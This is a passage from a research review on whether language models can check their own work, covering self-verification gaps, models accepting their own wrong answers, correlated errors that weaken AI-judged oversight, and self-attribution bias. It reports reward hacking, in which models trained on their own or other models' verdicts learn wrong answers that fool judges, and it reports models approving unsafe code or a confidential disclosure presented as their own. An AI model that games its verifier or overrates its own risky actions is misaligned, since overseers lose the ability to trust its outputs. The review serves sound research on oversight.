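Some qualities of health advice are easy to check and others are not, so it falls between facts and stories. Motwani and colleagues applied their training method to HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria. The trained model's score improved by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed. Training on a fixed list of criteria with absolute scores improved the score by only about 8% in both cases.

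The model judged its own responses by 13 general criteria that the team had based on HealthBench's marking schemes, so it may partly have learned what earns marks on the test. The criteria vary in how much knowledge they require. A verifier can see from a response whether it lists any side effects, but has to know the drug to tell whether the list is complete. HealthBench scores responses, not patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether the advice would have worked.

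Long-range advice, such as a plan to enter a new market, is hard to check because the results may take years to appear. Even then, a company that followed a model's plan will not know how an alternative would have turned out. Research proposals raise the same difficulty. A reader can check whether a proposal states a hypothesis and describes a control group, but the purpose of the research is to find out whether the idea is right.

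Motwani and colleagues suggest extending their method to such work by dividing it into stages, though they have not tested this. In a research task, the model would first learn to gather sources, then combine them, and finally write a report, and the judge would compare the output of each stage. Errors would be easier to trace than with a single score at the end. But people would still have to write the criteria, which can cover only the flaws they know to look for. This was Wentworth's objection to delegating alignment research. A proposal could pass every stage and still rest on an assumption nobody thought to question.

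No experiment described so far compares a model's choice among its own plans with the results of carrying them out. Researchers could have a model write several proposals for each of many problems and select one, then carry out both that proposal and another drawn at random. People who did not know which was which would assess the results. If 30% of the random proposals and 40% of the selected ones succeeded, a standard calculation suggests the experiment would need about 350 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

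Evidence would be easier to gather from proposals that people have already carried out, provided the results appeared after the model's training data ended. A model could predict which proposals had succeeded, and its predictions could be checked against the known results. But because people wrote those proposals, this would test whether a model can judge research, not whether it notices flaws in its own ideas.

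## Whether a model overlooks its own errors

A model could miss its own errors for two reasons. The gaps in knowledge and false beliefs that produced the errors may also prevent it from recognising them. Or it may have the knowledge to recognise them but judge more leniently because the conversation presents the answer as its own. Starting a new conversation can change how the answer is presented but not the model's weights, so it can only help with the leniency.

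### Wrong answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* tested six open models that accept images and text, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from five medical data sets, such as which organ a scan shows. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct without being told who had written it. Because the model couldn't see the earlier conversation, the most likely explanation for any errors it overlooked is that it used the same knowledge to answer and to check.

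On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model. The published averages imply that the models accepted about 81% of their right answers, so t exceeded f by only about 10 points. In one of the team's samples, the models answered 41% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy the verifier gain is about 3 points.

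Checking is not obviously easier than answering on such questions. To confirm that a lesion is in the left lung, the verifier has to find the lesion, just as the generator did. The 71% figure is also a poor guide to other subjects, because false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones for each of the five models the team tested.

### Own errors and other models' errors

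A verifier that accepts most of its own wrong answers may be just as lenient with other models' answers. To test this, the team had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, producing 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. They then used a statistical model to adjust for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each generator's errors were.

All six verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so these ratios can make the difference in acceptance rates look larger than it is. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own if the odds were 2.32 times higher, and 93% if they were 8.53 times higher.

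Some of this could come from a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. The team tested this on a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, a verifier accepted its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers, and its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones.

When a model judges its own answers, it accepts more of the right ones, which is useful, but f rises by more than t, so t − f is about 7 points lower on average. That is a serious loss for verifiers whose t − f is only about 10 points. However, the average depends heavily on one model. For Gemma-4-E4B, t − f was 26 points lower, while for Phi-4-Multimodal it was 7 points higher, and chance could explain the difference for three of the six models.

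Neither test identifies the cause. *Verification Mirage* mentions shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. A model can still respond to its own phrasing when the author's name is hidden.

### Answering again without seeing the answer

If most of the errors were random slips, a second attempt would rarely repeat them. The team gave each model the image and question again, without its earlier answer. When the first answer had been wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% became right on the second attempt.

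A model may repeat a wrong answer without being confident in it. In a related test, the team had the models always choose the most probable next token. A model would then tend to repeat its first answer even if it assigned that answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

Answering the question again was also a poor check. A verifier that accepted any answer matching its second attempt accepted about 90% of wrong answers, a higher share than a verifier that simply gave a verdict.

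Another explanation is that the models barely used the image. When the team replaced each image with the most similar one from the same data set, the verifier still accepted 74% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right answers that it had originally accepted. Some of the new images may have shown the same finding, which would justify the same verdict. In a smaller test, the team drew a box around the relevant part of the image. The verifiers then accepted fewer answers, but the drop was almost the same for right and wrong ones, so the box did not reliably help them tell the two apart.

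### A repair that uses the same weights

The team's repair, called MirageCheck, replaces the general question "is this correct?" with one specific test. It applies only to answers that the verifier has already accepted, and the same model does every step:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, which produces a rival answer.
2. In a step without the image, the model compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about a visible difference between them.
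3. In a new context, the model answers that question from the image, without seeing either of the competing answers.
4. The model receives this observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

Suppose the original answer places fluid around the left lung and the rival answer places it around the right. In the second step, the model might ask which side of the chest is whiter near the bottom. In the third, it would report a side without any reason to defend either diagnosis.

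Hiding which answer came first is a sensible precaution. In a separate test, the team swapped the roles of the original and rival answers, and Phi-4-Multimodal often accepted both. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

The table shows the effect of the repair on each model, averaged over the five data sets. The values of t − f are calculated from the published scores.

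| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | t − f before | t − f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 56% | 29% | 14 points | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 87% | 55% | 6 points | 23 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 46% | 38% | 18 points | 19 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 77% | 52% | 6 points | 16 points |
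| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 67% | 28% | 13 points | 24 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 92% | 67% | 5 points | 10 points |

The average false acceptance rate fell from 71.0% to 44.8%. Another table in the paper lists 72.9% and 39.5% instead, and the paper contains no explanation for the difference. With either set of figures, t − f roughly doubled, to between 20 and 23 points. For a generator that is right 41% of the time, the gain would rise from about 3 points to about 9.

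The repaired verifiers were stricter, accepting about 64% of right answers instead of 81%, but strictness alone does not explain the improvement. When the team withdrew the same number of acceptances at random on one data set, the verdicts became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Extra computation does not explain the improvement either. The repair takes about nine calls to the model, but in a direct comparison it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote among nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76%.

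Since the weights never changed, the models must have been able to detect some of the differences they missed in their ordinary verdicts, so those errors did not come from a complete lack of knowledge. The repair needs two differing answers to test, though, so it cannot help when the model repeats its error exactly.

The repair also failed on MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions. False acceptance fell from 76% to 42%, but the share of right answers accepted fell by about as much, from roughly 80% to 46%. The repair made the verifiers stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if they lacked the medical knowledge the questions required.

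The team also had models use their verdicts to revise their answers. Over five rounds with ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the data set, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were initially wrong. With the repair, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the repair prevented the decline but brought almost no improvement.

These models are weak. In one test, the team asked whether the centre of a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half, and gave the verifiers the coordinate that determined the answer. Only 60% of the verdicts were right, when guessing would achieve 50%. Much of the false acceptance may therefore reflect a weakness at verification that larger models would not share.

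### Mixed results from audio

A similar comparison using sound recordings gave a less consistent result. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that six models had written about recordings. Two other models labelled each step as right or wrong, and people reviewed the labels. The six models then judged the steps, and Zhao and colleagues compared each model's score on its own reasoning with its score on the others' reasoning.

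Two of the models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, were better at judging their own reasoning. The other four were worse at it, especially Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics among the open models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that generation and verification may fail in similar ways within one model, and that being a better critic does not prevent this.

However, the gap is a raw difference between scores. Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio were also good at answering the questions, so the errors left in their reasoning may have been harder for any critic to find. A strong model could then score worse on its own work without being more lenient towards it. The medical study adjusted for such differences between generators. Phi-4-Multimodal was tested in both studies. It was more lenient towards its own errors about images, but it was better at judging its own reasoning about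 audio than other models' reasoning. It is unclear whether this difference comes from the tasks or from the lack of adjustment in the audio study.

### Errors that different models share

Own-error dependence compares a model's errors with those of other models, so it leaves out the mistakes that all of them make, which can be numerous. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

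In the larger collection, having the same developer added about 7 points to the rate of agreement, and having the same basic architecture added about 8. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. The rate was far higher for two Llama models, which gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Meta had built one of them by adding vision to a model from the other's family. Models from different companies may not be independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of their joint errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

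They also had models grade other models, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. This method marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge made the same error, and marks a right answer as wrong when the judge got the question wrong. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. A model that graded its own answers this way would score 100%.

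Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that gave a verdict on each answer. To measure how alike two models are, they corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

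Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. Lu and colleagues similarly found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own.

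Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. All of these results are correlations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer work suggests that the overlap persists. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That may sound small, but it greatly reduces the value of a vote. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, their average verdict carries as much information as

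n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is also the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Repeated reviews by a single model are likely to be more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, ten reviews would be worth only 1.2 independent ones.

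Some of the measured overlap in errors may come from the reference grades, because two judges that differ from a doubtful grade in the same way have not necessarily made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, conventions missing from the grading instructions, or disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades.

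Using a verifier from another model family should therefore remove the part of the problem specific to the generator, but not the part caused by errors common to most models.

### The answer as the model's own turn

The same model can judge the same answer differently depending on where the answer appears. Khullar and colleagues studied this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their test with software bugs, they measured the chance that a working fix scored higher than a broken one, known as the AUROC. It fell from 0.99 when the fix was in a new context to between 0.89 and 0.92 when it was in the model's own turn.

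Those figures seem to come from one comparison, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated fixes that GPT-5 had written, not from an average over all ten models. The drop came mainly from broken fixes, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. This kind of leniency is harmful because it raises f more than t.

Every model showed self-attribution bias, though not in every setting. When models judged unsafe code they had written, they rated it as less risky if it appeared as their own earlier work, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

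Changing only the stated author had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' tests, where average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. In the coding tests, the bias was much weaker, or absent, when the model's turn contained code from another model. Something about the model's own output therefore seems to contribute to the bias, but the cause is still unknown.

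Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating code and found no consistent trend in the bias. They tested this on only one model, and their tasks were much shorter than the sessions in which coding systems now work.

The weaker effect on other models' code can mislead developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working and broken fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that presenting code this way was harmless, and might set too lenient a threshold for a model reviewing its own code.

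### Errors that a model corrects for others

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model corrects an error without being asked to look for one. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer and let the model continue. A model would correct the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it was in the user's message, but might end its answer without correcting the claim when it was in the model's own turn.

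The self-correction blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own turn / share corrected in the user's message).

If a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but 21% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The blind spot appeared at all levels of difficulty, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Because the error was identical in both positions, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

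Tsui attributes much of the effect to training data. People who write example answers rarely include a mistake followed by a correction, and most of the ordinary training sets he examined contained almost no words such as "wait" or "however" used to introduce one. When he fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved at mathematics even though almost none of the examples were mathematical, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

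Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, without any training. Tsui also reduced it in two models by changing their internal activity. He measured the average difference in activity between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's message. When he subtracted that difference while the model processed its own turn, the model corrected more errors. This is direct evidence that a model's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects a mistake.

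Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, while Khullar and colleagues found that the bias persists in them. Both findings can be true because the tests measure different behaviour. Tsui inserted an error partway through an answer, when the model could still change course, as reasoning training encourages it to do. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating after the model had finished its work. A model may readily correct itself while writing and still overrate the result.

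### What a new conversation removes

Moving the answer into a new conversation removes the cue behind both self-attribution bias and the blind spot. Khullar and colleagues consider the failure relatively easy to avoid this way. The main drawback is extra computation, because a new conversation has to process the text again, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the earlier processing.

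But the benefit for natural errors may be small. Tsui's 64.5% applies to errors that he inserted, most of which the models could recognise. When he also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, since it might have caught more with a better prompt.

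If the bias depends partly on the model's own output, a new conversation should help even less with planted errors. In Song's study, Claude wrote the texts but not the mistakes in them, which may be why Song found almost no difference between a review in a new session and a single review in the original one.

The medical models judged every answer in a new context, with no sign of who had written it, and were still more likely to accept their own errors. Shared knowledge or a preference for familiar phrasing could still explain this. To help separate the two causes, another model could reword the wrong answers before the verifier sees them. If the verifier still accepted its own errors more often, the wording could not be the reason.

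The size of the remaining blind spot also depends on the task and the model. In the code comparison, GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes in a new context had an AUROC of 0.99, which leaves little room for blind spots. That figure pools fixes for different problems, so some of it may come from recognising which problems are hard. Under the same conditions, the medical models could hardly tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They improved when they had to test one visible difference instead of giving a general verdict, except on the expert-level questions, where a narrower test could not supply the knowledge they lacked.

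## Whether the gap lasts as models improve

The type of training partly determines whether a model improves faster as a critic or as a generator. More pre-training improves both its answers and its checks, whereas training on its own verdicts improves its answers by teaching it to avoid errors its checks could already catch, so checking then helps less.

### More pre-training

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. It gave a probability that the answer was correct, reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament. The team then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all 128.

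On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute, at least for some ways of judging answers. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. The table gives the results for Qwen2 models when an answer needed a score of at least 8 out of 10 to pass.

| Parameters | Answers that were right | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
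| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The largest model's checks produced about a seventh of the possible improvement on an average question, while the smallest model's produced less than a fiftieth. But the largest model had the least room to improve, so its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

On Sudoku, a gap appeared only in the largest models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved a four-by-four puzzle on 8.8% of its attempts, and selecting answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. For the smaller Qwen2 models, the gap was almost zero. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that the pre-training data probably included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking Sudokus. So a task that is easier to check in theory can show no gap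 until a model is capable enough. Greater size did not help on factual questions from Natural Questions.

These trends may not carry over to the models people use, which have had further training. When the team tested chat and instruction-following versions, the relative gap grew with size for Llama 2 but not for Qwen1.5 or Qwen2.5. This may be because developers already use a model's judgments of its own answers in this later training, so another check would add less.

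### Errors that are harder to detect

Song and colleagues also had the Qwen2 models check one another, scoring each answer by the probability the checking model gave to "Correct". Selecting answers by the 72-billion-parameter model's scores raised the smallest model's accuracy by 24.9 points, but the 72-billion-parameter model's own accuracy by only 2.4. The larger model had fewer errors to remove, but that does not explain the whole difference, since the improvement was about 34% of the distance to a perfect score for the smallest model and 13% for the larger one.

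In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, and found that stronger generators' errors were harder to detect. Strong generators fail on harder questions, so the team controlled for difficulty by comparing errors on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all verifiers showed a similar pattern, which also appeared on knowledge and reasoning questions. In the cases the team examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

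Verifiers that were better at solving problems generally gave more accurate verdicts. On questions of medium difficulty, accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's problem-solving ability, but on hard mathematics questions it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o added little more than a verifier with 7 billion parameters, because both missed most of the errors. A developer therefore cannot count on a somewhat better verifier to restore the benefit of checking.

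When a model that checks its own work improves, both effects occur at once. The relative gap suggests that checks improved slightly faster than answers during pre-training, which fits Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries. Reasoning training had the opposite result in Lu and colleagues' tests. Models gained less from judging their own answers, although they became better at judging answers from other model families.

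### Training on the model's own verdicts

A developer can also use a model's verdicts to train it. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models answer GSM8K questions, fine-tuned each model on the answers it judged correct, and repeated the process. Accuracy rose, but the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct", the gap almost disappeared after one round. Part of the early rise in accuracy came from the smaller models learning the required answer format.

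Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how such training can work at all. A model cannot gain new information from its own output. But it may be able to recognise good answers that it rarely writes, and would otherwise find only by drawing many answers and checking them. Training on its verdicts makes those answers more likely on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

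π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(r(y | x)/β),

where π is the probability of writing answer y to question x, r is the model's own score for that answer, and β controls the strength of the training. Each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and all the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a question has five candidate answers, of which only A is right. The verifier always gives A and B a score of 2, C a score of 1, and D and E a score of 0. With β at about 0.72, each round multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 16, C by 4, and D and E by 1.

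| Answer | Score | At the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 2 | 30.0% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| B (wrong) | 2 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 20.0% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 20.0% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| E (wrong) | 0 | 20.0% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gap | | 33.2 points | 9.3 points | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |

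The gap in each column is the improvement from applying the verifier's weights once more. It shrinks even though the verifier has not become worse, because the generator has almost stopped writing answers that the verifier would score low. Accuracy levels off near 75% because the verifier gives A and B the same score. The remaining quarter of the answers are wrong, but the verifier gives them all full marks. A gap of zero after training therefore does not mean that the errors are gone, and an overseer can no longer use the verifier's approval to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

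The variety of answers also shrinks, from five to two in the example. Song and colleagues measured this by the share of questions on which at least one of a model's attempts was right. From round to round, this share rose when the model had a few attempts per question but fell when it had many, up to 128. The model had therefore lost right answers to some questions that it used to produce occasionally.

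To find out why, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with two other verifiers. The loss did not occur when an answer key decided which answers to keep, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model decided. They conclude that the generator settles on wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which can happen with any fallible verifier, even one much stronger than the generator.

### Learning the errors that a verifier accepts

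The result is worse if the verifier scores a wrong answer above the right one. Suppose B scores 3 instead of 2. The share of right answers rises from 30% to 39% after the first round, because D and E become rarer, then falls to 16% after the second and 4% after the third. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the model was steadily improving.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a base model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, according to the probability it gave that its own answer was correct. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a copy trained with the answer key. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had started to repeat its final answer many times or to add empty assurances that this answer was the only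 logical conclusion.

The early improvement is strong evidence that a model's own verdicts can be useful for training, but it does not guarantee good results later in training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse when the reward was agreement with the model's own most common answer.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a case in which training never helped. (This is not the Zhou who led *Variation in Verification*.) Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to make the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. The required answer format didn't allow any reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The table shows the effect of the training; its last two rows come from one of three runs.

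| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| t − f | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |

The formula for verifier gain implies that keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy by about 7 points before training and about 1 point afterwards. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after the first round. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, the acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

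These numbers are extreme because the model was wrong so often. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because at worst the verifier accepts every answer. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the acceptance rate ended up only 9 to 13 points above accuracy. More capable models are less prone to this inflation on questions they usually get right, but people most need oversight on questions that models often get wrong. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the inflation occurred in only three of five runs.

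*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports that a larger verifier from the same family is harder to exploit. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 steps against fixed verifiers. With a verifier built from the same base model, the share of answers accepted rose from 78% to 99% while accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. The larger verifier therefore prevented the loss in accuracy, but it didn't produce the gain of about 5 points that came from training with the answer key. It accepted one wrong answer that was correct in every step except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

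*Rate or Fate?* gives the rule that accuracy rises whenever t exceeds f. That rule is compatible with these results because t and f can change during training. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the outcome depended on what fraction of the initially accepted answers were wrong. When half were wrong, acceptance rose and correctness fell from the start, but when a tenth were wrong, both rose throughout the simulation.

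A verifier's mistakes also do no harm if the generator never learns to exploit them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared verifiers on a task whose answers can be scored exactly. Training against one lenient verifier lowered the true score from 0.73 to 0.67, while the verifier's own score was 0.94. But training against a language-model judge raised the true score to 0.87, about as much as training on the exact score did.

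### Renewing the verifier

If the problem is that the verifier stays the same while the generator changes, one solution is to keep updating the verifier, as Shao and colleagues did for DeepSeekMath-V2. But in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the verifier always had the generator's current weights, and accuracy still collapsed. Earlier in training, a frozen copy of the original model had worked about as well as the updated verifier. Updating the verifier's weights gave it no evidence about which answers were right.

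Giving the verifier a few right answers made a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts included the right answer in its prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is encouraging for work where people can establish only a few answers because each one takes a lot of work. But GSM8K questions are much alike, so the result may not hold if the questions with known answers are easier than the rest.

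Other results suggest that renewal works best when it brings in outside evidence. In *StraTA* (2026), a model doing multi-step tasks judged which of its own steps were faulty. The accuracy of these judgements, as assessed by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. The model was also rewarded for completing the task, which could have corrected its judgements indirectly. *NOVER* (2025) updated its measure of quality to match the model as it trained, which greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

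The kind of self-reward may matter too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every reward based on a model's internal state, such as its confidence, caused performance to rise and then fall, while self-verification kept improving the model. The paper attributes the difference to tasks where checking is easier than answering. On such tasks, a check gives the model information that its confidence alone does not.

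### Combining different checks

When verification methods make different mistakes, one can catch wrong answers that another misses. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, Song and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.39 between the scores from three verification methods. Keeping only the answers that passed several checks generally widened the gap, even though the same model made every check.

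However, the team applied these combinations to answers from models that had not been trained to pass them. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. When Zhou rewarded answers only if judges from three model families all accepted them, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

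According to Zhou, this happens because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes a wrong answer more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept it, and so does any vote among them. A combination of checks should hold up better if one of them uses different evidence, such as the result of running a program, because more convincing text does not change that result.

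### Spending more on checking than on answering

A developer could also maintain the gap by giving the verifier more computation than the generator, but repeating the same check may not help much. When Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models judge each answer 64 times, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers.

Making the check more thorough worked much better in Zhou's tests. Even when prompted to recompute the solution, the judge accepted 72% of the trained generator's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted about 1%. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the generator's answer. When this version served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

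This success is weak evidence that checking is easier than answering. The judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems itself, while the generator had to answer without reasoning and was right only a fifth of the time. The judge used the extra computation to answer the question again, and a developer could have given that computation to the generator instead. The method would also be of little use on problems the judge can't solve. When models judged their own and other models' programs, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

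### Frontier models

None of these studies measures the gap across successive frontier models, so they do not establish whether it grows or shrinks as those models improve. The newest models in Song and colleagues' study date from 2024, and the models Zhou trained on their own verdicts had at most 14 billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests that more capable verifiers are harder to exploit. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training quickly learned to deceive small judges with misleading calculations, but GPT-4o resisted these attempts. The paper suggests that judges may become more reliable faster than generators learn to exploit them, at least in formal reasoning.

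Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar difference when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give medical answers that met a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger verifier, frontier models that judged the answers without the criteria preferred those from before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

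In both studies, the verifier was a different model from the generator and could be much stronger. A model that checks its own work lacks this advantage, because as it gets better at checking, its errors also become subtler. In Xiang and colleagues' code review test, GPT-5.5 gained from reviewing its own programs, while Claude Opus 4.7, whose first drafts were more accurate, did not. This is consistent with the gap shrinking as models improve, but two models from different developers cannot show a trend.

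A direct test would compare successive models from one developer on the same questions, with the same number of attempts and limits on reasoning. The questions would need to be hard enough that even the newest model often got them wrong. The test would also need to report how many of its own wrong answers each model accepted, along with the absolute and relative gaps, because a gap can be close to zero either when a model makes almost no errors or when it cannot recognise them.
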